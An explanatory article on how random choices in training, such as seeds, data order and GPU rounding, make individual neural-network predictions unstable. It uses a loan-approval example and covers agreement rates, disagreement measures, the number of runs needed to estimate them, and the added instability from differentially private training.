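# Certifying that a neural network's prediction does not depend on chance in training

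## What training leaves to chance and what a certificate would show

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, and part of what it learns depends on random draws. Two networks trained on the same data with the same settings can therefore be equally accurate overall but give different answers for the same person. Suppose a bank uses its past loans to train a network that approves or refuses applicants. The engineers set the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, to 1, and the resulting network refuses a particular applicant. If they had set the seed to 2 and kept the same loan records and lending policy, they would have produced a network that was just as accurate on past cases but approved that applicant.

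US credit laws like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to justify refusing a loan. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the lender may struggle to explain why it needed the model that refused. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) sort a developer's choices into intentional ones, made knowing their effect; conventional ones, which follow habit or convenience; and arbitrary ones, whose effect nobody can tell until after training. Most real choices are a mixture, but the choice of seed is almost purely arbitrary.

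### How a network arrives at a label

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here a list of numbers such as income and existing debts, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. When there are two labels, it often computes a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of the positive label, and compares that score with a threshold. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure. The threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If approving a defaulter costs the bank four times as much as losing a good customer, the threshold for approval is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. An applicant at 0.81 gets the loan and one at 0.79 does not, so a small shift in the score can change the decision.

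A neural network computes its score through layers of simple sums, and its weights are the numbers that multiply the inputs of those sums. Training looks for weights that give a low loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the recorded outcomes, averaged over the training data. Gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step normally uses only a small batch of examples, which reduces the computation needed but also makes the path of the weights depend on which examples are grouped together.

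Some models' predictions do not depend on chance in training. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model with one weight per input, has a single best setting of the weights for a given dataset. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, refitted such a model 100 times on fixed data with a deterministic optimiser, and changing the seed had no effect on anyone's predicted risk. The predictions of their larger neural network did change with the seed. It had 33,841 adjustable numbers and, in one condition, 500 training records. Very many settings of so many numbers fit 500 records about equally well, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts and the path it takes.

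### Which choices a seed fixes

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the sources of randomness in a training run (one complete execution of the training procedure). The first five rows below follow that list, and the last comes from *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021).

| Choice | What happens | Does a seed fix it? |
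|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The software draws each weight at random, typically from a bell curve centred on zero | Yes, on one machine and software version |
| Data order | The software shuffles the examples, often again before each pass through the data | Yes, likewise |
| Augmentation | The software alters examples at random, for instance by flipping a photograph left to right | Yes, likewise |
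| Dropout | At each step the software sets some of the network's internal outputs to zero at random | Yes, likewise |
| Hardware rounding | Parallel processors add long sums in varying orders, and each order rounds differently | No |
| One training record | The dataset happens to include or lack one particular case | No, this is a change in the data |

Each seeded source of randomness can have its own seed. Summers and Dinneen used separate seeds to vary one source at a time while holding the others constant.

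Rounding can also make training runs differ, even though it involves no random numbers. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines the pieces can differ from one run to the next. The discrepancy is tiny, 0.003% for one operation that Summers and Dinneen tested, but every later training step builds on it. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, gave several runs the same starting weights and the same data order. The runs still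 had identical weights after 10,000 steps on an ordinary processor, but their weights differed within 100 steps on a GPU.

The same seed can also give different results on another machine. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds (*Reproducibility*, 2026). Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from one seed. They distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result to the last bit on different hardware. To achieve reproducibility, they compute every sum in one fixed order and derive each random number directly from the seed and its position in the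 sequence.

An engineer who accepts the constraints of tools like *CertiSum* can now repeat a training run exactly. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training in a 4-bit number format that matches bit for bit across AMD and Nvidia GPUs and across different ways of dividing the work, often at higher speed than common 16-bit training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' 2021 description of hardware nondeterminism as "unavoidable" is therefore out of date.

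However, a run that can be repeated exactly may still give an answer that depends on its seed. If the bank retrains with seed 1 and gets the same refusal to the last decimal place, it still does not know whether seed 2 would also lead to a refusal.

The missing record is on the list because a bank's file of past loans contains whatever cases happened to reach it. Whether one stranger's loan from years ago is among them has little to do with the merits of today's applicant. Black and colleagues therefore treat leaving out a single record as arbitrary, like changing the seed, and study the two separately.

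### Mode prediction and agreement rate

Black and colleagues also define the setup formally. A training pipeline $\mathcal{P}$ is a procedure that takes a random state $S$ and returns a model $\mathcal{P}(S)$. The random state holds the arbitrary choices under study, such as the starting weights, alone or together with the identity of one omitted record. Everything else, including the architecture and the optimiser, stays fixed. Since $S$ is drawn from a probability distribution, the model also has a distribution, called the model distribution, and the bank's deployed network is one draw from it.

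For a particular input $x$, the mode prediction is the label that models from the distribution give most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y} \Pr_S\left[\mathcal{P}(S)(x) = y\right]$$

The agreement rate is the probability that a fresh training run gives that label:

$$a(x) = \Pr_S\left[\mathcal{P}(S)(x) = g(x)\right]$$

Suppose the bank could train 1,000 networks that perfectly represented the distribution. For applicant A, 970 networks predict "approve" and 30 predict "refuse", so the mode prediction is "approve" and the agreement rate is 0.97. For applicant B, 520 predict "refuse" and 480 predict "approve", so the mode prediction is "refuse" and the agreement rate is 0.52. With two labels, the agreement rate $a$ cannot fall below one half, and two independent runs disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$, which is about 6% for A and just under 50% for B. With more labels, the mode prediction can come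 from fewer than half the runs.

Applicant B shows why the two quantities need separate names. With enough runs, the bank could establish beyond reasonable doubt that B's mode prediction is "refuse", even though almost half of fresh runs would approve the loan.

Real cases can be this lopsided. Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regression models on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. All 100 models gave one person the same label, but they split so evenly on another that the label depended on which model was used. The models were trained on different subsamples of the records, not with different seeds. An agreement rate depends on which training choices are varied, so one person can have a high rate across seeds and a low one across data samples.

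The agreement rate is also different from the network's own score. A score of 0.95 for "approve" is the output of one model. Black and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such scores may not indicate how consistent a prediction is across starting weights.

The model distribution is narrower than the Rashomon set, the set of all models in a class whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Ganesh and colleagues widen that definition to cover any performance measures a developer cares about, and models that use other architectures or other ways of preparing the data. A single pipeline will never produce most of the models in this wider set. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that whenever a model falls short of the best achievable accuracy, some other model of similar accuracy predicts differently. So even an agreement rate of 1 would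 not fully answer the refused applicant, because an equally accurate model of another design might approve the loan that every run of this bank's pipeline would refuse.

### Three things a certificate can vary

In machine learning, a certificate usually concerns altered inputs. *Robust Privacy* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a certificate for input $x$ supplies a radius $R$ such that the model's prediction stays the same for every $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le R$. It is meant to rule out adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to change the label. Some methods prove the radius outright by bounding everything the network could compute in that neighbourhood. Others run the model on many noisy copies of the input and give a radius that is wrong with at most a chosen small probability.

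All of this concerns one model and many inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, defines certifiability as something established by computation on the deployed model. Chance in training involves one input and many models, nearly all of which have never been trained. A robustness certificate for one model does not cover the others. The seed-1 network might refuse the applicant at every income within $500 of the stated figure, while the seed-2 network approves the applicant across the same range.

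A certificate can instead let the training data vary. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes an interval for each weight that contains every value training could produce from a slightly altered dataset, then checks whether the prediction stays the same for all weights in those intervals. It first treats the starting weights and the data order as "arbitrary, but fixed", and later drops the assumption about order. A bank with this guarantee would know that a few different records could not have changed the refusal given those starting weights, though different starting weights might have changed it.

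A stability certificate shows that a fresh training run, with new random choices, would give the same label for a particular input, either with certainty or with a known probability of error. It must specify which choices it covers, since stability across starting weights is a weaker claim than stability across both starting weights and the removal of any one training record. A certification method also needs an outcome for inputs it cannot certify. The verifiers in *Lipschitz Thinking* may return "unknown". Similarly, the voting method of Black and colleagues abstains, declining to give a label when the evidence for a stable answer is too weak.

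### Stability and correctness

Accuracy measures how often a network's predictions are correct, and stability measures how often they match those of other training runs. Each only loosely limits the other. If two networks are each right about eight applicants out of ten, they agree on all ten when they make the same two errors and disagree on four when their errors fall on different people. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two models' rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 40% here. The rate can fall anywhere between zero and that limit, so they argue that stability needs to be measured separately.

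Shared errors are common. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 networks of one design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with different starting weights and batches. The networks classified the images in almost the same way, including the ones they got wrong. This is compatible with the loan case, because networks can agree on most inputs while the seed determines the prediction for a minority.

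Every training run could make the same mistake. If the bank's loan officers spent years wrongly turning down people from one district, every run learns from those decisions and may refuse a creditworthy applicant who lives there. The agreement rate would then be close to 1 and a stability certificate would be valid, even though the refusal was a mistake. A low agreement rate doesn't prove error either, since applicant B's narrow majority for "refuse" may well be right. It does show that B's result depended on the seed, because the data and the training procedure alone had not determined it.

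## How random choices in training change individual predictions

The seed can determine whether applicant B gets the loan because training magnifies small differences. If two runs start with almost the same weights, their weights can become more different during gradient descent, and the final models can score some applicants differently. The initial difference may be a new shuffle of the data or something as small as a rounding error.

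### How a small difference grows

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, and rounding makes the sum of such numbers depend on the order of addition, as in the earlier three-digit example. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a program added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

Some GPU operations add numbers in the same order every time. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit. Results vary when each processor core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, because the cores finish in no fixed order. In large language models, the only common operation with this problem is part of computing gradients, so it affects training but not the finished model's answers. Switching to another type of GPU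 can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the software chooses how to split up a multiplication partly according to the chip, so two types of GPU may add the same numbers in different orders.

To see what gradient descent does with such a difference, take a network with a single weight $w$ and a loss $L(w)$. Each step moves the weight downhill by the slope of the loss times the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the step size. If two runs are a small distance $\delta_t$ apart at step $t$, their distance one step later is approximately

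$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \left(1 - \eta L''(w)\right)\delta_t$$

where $L''(w)$ is the curvature of the loss. In a valley the curvature is positive and the runs move closer together, provided the steps are not too large. On a ridge the curvature is negative and they move apart. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature of 2, each step shrinks the gap by 20%. With a curvature of −1, each step widens it by 10%, and a gap of half a billionth would reach 1 in about 225 steps if the runs stayed on the ridge.

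A neural network's loss is not convex, so it can have separate valleys where training runs end up, unlike the convex loss of a linear model. A simple example is $L(w) = (w^2-1)^2/4$, which has a peak at 0 and valleys at −1 and 1. With the same learning rate, a run that starts at 0.001 is very close to 1 after 100 steps, and a run that starts at −0.001 is very close to −1. Both runs end with a loss of almost zero, so the training loss is no basis for choosing between them. A real network has many more weights and valleys, and networks from two valleys with the same loss can give a new applicant different scores.

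Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight of a linear model by a single bit, and the whole path of training stayed close to the original. Across a set of such models, no test predictions changed. When they added a single hidden layer, the final loss varied more than 10,000 times as much.

In their main experiment, they made the same change to a 14-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They changed one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept every seed and setting the same. The accuracies of the changed and original networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. When training ended after 500 epochs, both networks were about 90% accurate.

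Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight. On average, two of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. When they varied every source of randomness at once, two networks disagreed on 10.7%. On ImageNet, a one-bit change also caused almost as much disagreement as all sources together (20.6% against 20.7%). It had less effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that their network classified with 99% accuracy, where it caused disagreement on 0.30% of images, against 0.56% for all sources together.

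### When the sensitivity fades

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training a small change matters. They trained a network partway, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then finished training both with the same data order and augmentation, so that any difference came from that one change. To check whether the two networks had ended up in different valleys of the loss, they measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They call this rise a barrier.

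Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, because reordering the neurons within a layer moves the weights without changing what the network computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore looked for a reordering that would align the two networks. The ones they found did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal outputs also differed. They conclude that the runs probably learned different functions, though they can't rule out that a better reordering exists. The formula above predicts that the distance between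 runs grows exponentially when the curvature is constant and negative, but they did not observe exponential growth. The formula explains why runs can separate, but it doesn't predict how fast they do in practice.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this early fading. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let a source of randomness vary, but the final accuracy still varied almost as much as usual. The results probably differ because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one small change and kept everything else the same. Repeated differences can separate two runs when a single tiny change no longer does. Networks without a barrier between them can also disagree on individual inputs. Giving all the bank's runs the same first few epochs would therefore probably not settle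 applicant B's case.

Some training choices reduce the sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable with wider, shallower networks, larger batches and a longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises. Combining a wide network with a long warm-up helped further but did not remove the barriers. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable than new ones, but for some language tasks, longer initial training made the later training less stable. Reducing sensitivity may slow training. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), a network trained fastest at a learning rate where nearly all starting points were sensitive to small changes.

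### Which source of randomness matters most

Summers and Dinneen found that each source of randomness in training had almost the same effect. Varying only the starting weights, data order, augmentation or hardware rounding made two networks disagree on 10.5% to 10.7% of images, as much as varying all of them together. They explain this by their finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces a very different network, so any source that changes the weights at all sets off the same instability.

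Other experiments have found that some sources of randomness have larger effects than others. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, with five runs per condition. Varying only the starting weights produced almost as much disagreement as varying everything, while varying only the data order and augmentation produced about 5.7% and hardware rounding alone produced 3.7%. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) studied image generators in *The FID Lottery*, scoring them by how closely the statistics of 50,000 generated images matched those of real ones. The random noise that this kind of training adds at every step caused the most variation in the score, with a standard deviation of 0.336. Rounding alone had almost no effect on the score, even though it left the final weights 5–6% apart. However, the score describes a whole set of images, so it can stay the same while individual images change.

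For language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports similar variation from starting weights and data order, but five models per condition are too few to establish which matters more. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, used 4,000 runs per condition on CIFAR-10 and also found that, after long training, varying one source of randomness was enough to produce the full variation between runs.

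| Experiment | Measure | All sources | Starting weights only | Data order only | Hardware rounding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Disagreement between two runs | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Disagreement between two runs | 8.0% | 7.9% | 5.7% (with augmentation) | 3.7% |
| Jordan, 64 epochs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | 0.160 | 0.158 | About the same | Not tested |
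| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | Standard deviation of loss | 0.0082 | 0.0076 | 0.0072 | Not tested |
| Dufour and colleagues | Standard deviation of image score | 0.438 | 0.294 | 0.221 | 0.047 |

Part of the disagreement may come from how long the networks trained. When Jordan trained for a single epoch, varying one source produced 25–40% less variation than varying all three seeded sources, but this difference had disappeared by 32 epochs. In a variant of the one-bit experiment, Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the changed network's predictions differed from the original's on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. Training length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Dufour and colleagues trained their image generators for 400,000 steps and still found clear differences between sources.

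The sources' contributions also overlap. If the sources in the image generators were independent, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.50, but Dufour and colleagues measured 0.44. Removing one source therefore reduces the variation by less than its separate figure suggests. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise warn against adding up the contributions. They trained networks on five tasks, with 200 seeds for each source, and found that the choice of training examples caused the most variance in performance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order.

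*Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, June 2026) made a similar comparison for knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "France has capital Paris". The models tested fill in missing facts by representing each person, place or thing as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers separately varied the starting weights, the data order, dropout and the random choice of false facts to train against. Each alone caused about as much instability as all four together. Training with identical seeds on five different types of GPU had a similarly large effect. Instability depended more on the type of model than on the source of randomness, though small differences between sources would be hard to detect with only five runs per condition.

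The standard accuracy scores of these models barely changed between runs, but for most models around 40% of the top-ranked answers changed. The TransE model was much steadier, and at least 80% of its top answers stayed the same. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) also reports that changing the type of GPU can leave accuracy similar while predictions differ widely, which matters for proving which seed a developer used.

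If the bank fixed only the starting weights, most of the disagreement would probably remain. The bank also can't assume that testing one source of randomness covers the others, because two sources may each change 10% of predictions on average but affect different applicants.

### Why accuracy hardly depends on the seed

Jordan asked whether a network that scores well on a test is better or just lucky on those images. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some runs scored above 95%.

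The higher accuracy of networks trained with these seeds barely carried over to other images. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and ranked the 64-epoch networks by accuracy on the first. On the second half, the top quarter were only 0.02 points better than average, and the best network was no better than average. After short training, by contrast, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

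The networks' errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five differed from independence by more than two percentage points.

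A test of $n$ images is then like tossing $n$ coins, each with its own bias. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, the variance of test accuracy should be

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-epoch networks, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured figure was 0.149. Jordan proves that the measured variance minus the predicted variance, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy on the whole population that the test images come from. The estimated standard deviation on that population is 0.033 points. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, it is 0.034 points.

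Jordan therefore argues that variation between seeds is mostly harmless for overall performance. A developer gains almost nothing by trying many seeds and keeping the best, and one run is enough to judge a training procedure. For the bank, this would mean that seeds 1 and 2 make about the same number of mistakes on future applicants.

Jordan also documents limits to this argument. One is distribution shift, where the new inputs differ systematically from the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, the same ImageNet networks had an estimated standard deviation of 0.257 points, over seven times the figure for ordinary test photographs. Two other shifted collections gave about 0.18. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) similarly found that, in other models, starting weights and data order affected accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input but not on familiar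 ones. A bank that trains a model on salaried workers and then uses it to lend to freelancers could therefore find that some seeds really do produce worse models.

The other exception is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a specific task) when it is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 for the larger one. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had reported large improvements from fine-tuning repeatedly and keeping the best result. Jordan's analysis supports doing this for the larger model, but for the smaller one it would mostly select runs that scored well on the validation data by chance.

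*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments, each run with 100 random seeds. Models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand, produced nearly three times as many unusually poor runs as image classifiers did. A good average score did not reliably mean that a model had no such runs.

### Why one person's result still does

Even where Jordan's argument holds, it concerns the total number of errors, not which inputs are misclassified. Photograph 776 was classified correctly in 21,736 of 60,000 runs (36.2%), although the networks were almost equally accurate overall. If the photograph were a loan application, the applicant's result would depend heavily on the seed. Photograph 796 was classified correctly in a majority of runs, so its agreement rate is the share that were correct, 0.607. The agreement rate for photograph 776 may be higher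 than 36.2%, because some wrong label may have been more common than the correct one.

Jordan shows how accuracy can be stable across training runs while individual predictions change. Suppose a share $q$ of runs would approve each applicant in a group, and the same share of the group would repay. Researchers have found that trained networks approximately satisfy this condition, known as class-wise calibration. Two runs disagree about one of these applicants with probability $2q(1-q)$. A single run is wrong with the same probability, which is the sum of $q(1-q)$ for approving someone who would default and $(1-q)q$ for refusing someone who would repay. Averaged over all applicants, the disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate.

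The variance of a single applicant's error is $q(1-q)$, half the chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, the variance of accuracy over $n$ applicants is about the error rate divided by $2n$. For a bank with a 10% error rate and 10,000 applicants, the standard deviation of accuracy is only 0.22 percentage points, but two runs would give different answers for about 1,000 applicants.

In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10, networks disagreed with each other about as often as they were wrong: they disagreed on 10.7% of images and were wrong on 10%. The two rates were further apart on ImageNet, where the networks disagreed on 21% of images and were wrong on 28%.

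Because the errors are independent, the bank also cannot fix the problem by choosing a better seed. A network that is right about applicant B is no more likely than the others to be right about the next borderline applicant.

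## Measuring how much one prediction depends on the training run

The bank can measure how arbitrary applicant B's result is, although it can't make the result less arbitrary by choosing a better seed. It can retrain the network with fresh seeds and record what each network would decide about B. Researchers summarise these decisions in several ways, and for a yes-or-no decision most of the summaries can be calculated from the agreement rate.

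### Measures for a yes-or-no decision

If an applicant's agreement rate $p$ is 0.9, nine runs in ten would refuse the loan. The disagreement is the probability that one of two independent runs refuses and the other approves. Either run could be the one that refuses, so the disagreement is $2p(1-p) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18$. It is highest, at 0.5, when the runs split evenly.

*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) doubles this figure so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The rescaled disagreement is $4p(1-p) = 0.36$, which is four times the variance of the decision across runs if an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Cooper and colleagues measure how often two models agree, which they call self-consistency. Here it is $1-2p(1-p) = 0.82$. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI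 Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of models in the minority, called the conflict ratio, which here is $1-p = 0.1$.

| Agreement rate | Conflict ratio | Disagreement | Rescaled disagreement | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 (applicant B) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 0.97 (applicant A) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
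| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

These scales are easy to confuse. Someone who mistook the rescaled 0.36 for the ordinary disagreement would conclude that only 76% of runs agree, not 90%. The figures are also not directly comparable across studies, because each study varies different things. Kulynych and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the random draws in training, Cooper and colleagues train on different samples of the data, and Frohnapfel and colleagues vary the data, the seed and the model's settings together.

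### How many runs an estimate needs

The bank doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it from $m$ training runs. If it puts the observed share $\hat p$ straight into the formula, the result will on average be too low, because a small sample tends to look more unanimous than the distribution it came from. (A single run never disagrees with itself.) Kulynych and colleagues prove that a factor of $m/(m-1)$ removes this bias exactly:

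$$\hat\mu = 4\,\frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

With ten runs and nine refusals, the estimate is 0.40 instead of 0.36. The bank could also count the pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and the one approving run disagrees with each of the other nine, so the share of pairs that disagree is 9/45 = 0.20, exactly half the rescaled estimate. Miller and Blume call this share the empirical decision flip rate.

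Kulynych and colleagues also give the first bound on how far such an estimate can be from the truth. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the observed share is within

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2m}}$$

of the true one. Since $4p(1-p)$ never changes more than four times as fast as $p$, the error in the disagreement is at most about $4\eta$. The exact bound is

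$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \frac{1}{m-1} + \frac{4m}{m-1}\,\eta\,(1+\eta)$$

For 5,000 runs and 95% confidence, this gives an error of at most 0.08. Solving for $m$ shows that an error of at most 0.1 needs 3,119 runs and an error of at most 0.05 needs 12,140, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

These figures are for one applicant, but the bank can use the same 5,000 trained networks to score every other applicant. However, the chance that at least one estimate is badly off grows with the number of applicants. To keep that chance below $\rho$ for $k$ applicants, the bank can allow each estimate a failure probability of $\rho/k$, which changes $\ln(2/\rho)$ to $\ln(2k/\rho)$. For 10,000 applicants, the logarithm rises from 3.7 to 12.9, so the bank needs about 17,500 runs rather than 5,000 to keep the same accuracy.

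The bound is pessimistic because it has to hold for every value of $p$. Kulynych and colleagues found smaller errors when they checked it on an example, and for $p = 0.9$ the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.03 after 5,000 runs. They could train that many small logistic regression models for each setting they studied, but only 50 neural networks, for which the bound is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank needs far fewer runs if it only wants to know whether an applicant's majority label is statistically secure and the majority is large.

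### How privacy protection adds disagreement

Kulynych and colleagues studied training methods that add randomness on purpose. A lender may want to make sure that nobody can work out from its model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Differential privacy is a formal version of this. A training method $T$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $A$ of possible models,

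$$\Pr[T(D)\in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D')\in A] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Useful methods meet this condition by adding random noise during or after training, so the model depends on the noise.

In one simple case the disagreement has an exact formula. A logistic regression model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get $\theta^\top x$, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves when the sum is positive. Suppose the bank trains the model normally and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The sum then shifts by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input vector. The probability of approval is

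$$p_x = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top x}{\sigma\,\|x\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the rescaled disagreement is $4p_x(1-p_x)$.

A model with weights of 2 and −1 gives an applicant with inputs 0.6 and 0.8 a weighted sum of 0.4 and a score of 0.60. The input has length 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the probability of approval is $\Phi(2) = 0.977$, and the rescaled disagreement, which would be zero without the noise, is 0.09. Halving $\varepsilon$ with this method means doubling the noise, which lowers the probability of approval to $\Phi(1) = 0.841$ and raises the disagreement to 0.53.

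A confident score from the original model doesn't guarantee a stable decision. A second applicant, with inputs 3 and 4, gets a much more confident score than the first, 0.88. But this applicant's sum and input length are both five times as large as the first's, so the probability of approval is the same for both.

Other private training methods have no such formula, so Kulynych and colleagues measured the disagreement by retraining. They trained 5,000 logistic regression models per setting for four datasets about people, and 50 neural networks per setting for the CIFAR-10 photographs. For the photographs, they treated each of the ten classes as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the results. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

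| Task | Change in $\varepsilon$ | Average rescaled disagreement | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant breast tumour | 2.5 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.62 | AUC 0.85 to 0.76 |
| Choice of contraception | 2.5 to 0.5 | 0.37 to 0.90 | AUC 0.68 to 0.58 |
| Skin disease | 2.5 to 0.5 | 0.70 to 0.96 | AUC 0.83 to 0.62 |
| Credit card approval | 2.5 to 0.5 | 0.93 to 1.00 | AUC 0.62 to 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 to 2.22 | 0.06 to 0.11 | Accuracy 71% to 65% |

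Stronger privacy raised the disagreement in every case. The credit models with the strongest privacy were barely better than chance and, unsurprisingly, disagreed about nearly everyone. On CIFAR-10, a minority of predictions were much less stable than the average. At the strongest privacy setting, 5% of the images had a disagreement of 0.81 or more.

One record in the tumour data belongs to a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. For this patient, the rescaled disagreement at the weakest privacy setting was about 0.55, which means that roughly 84% of models gave the correct answer. At the strongest setting, only 58% did.

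Stronger privacy also makes models less accurate, which could explain the extra disagreement. To check, Kulynych and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy on artificial data. Disagreement still depended on the privacy setting, and for some inputs it rose from 0 to 0.8 while accuracy fell by only one percentage point. A more accurate private training method would therefore not necessarily give more stable decisions.

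Kulynych and colleagues argue that the randomness in private training does not amount to a fair lottery between equally qualified applicants. Training draws the noise only once and then applies the same model to everybody, which they consider no fairer than picking people in alphabetical order. Telling applicants about the disagreement is also difficult, because an estimate based on private records can leak information about those records. It is not yet known whether developers can publish useful estimates without weakening the privacy guarantee.

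### Measures for risk scores

A yes-or-no measure misses changes that don't cross the threshold. If one network predicts a 10% risk that a patient will die and another predicts 30%, a doctor who treats everyone above 7% would treat the patient either way, but would probably want to know about the difference.

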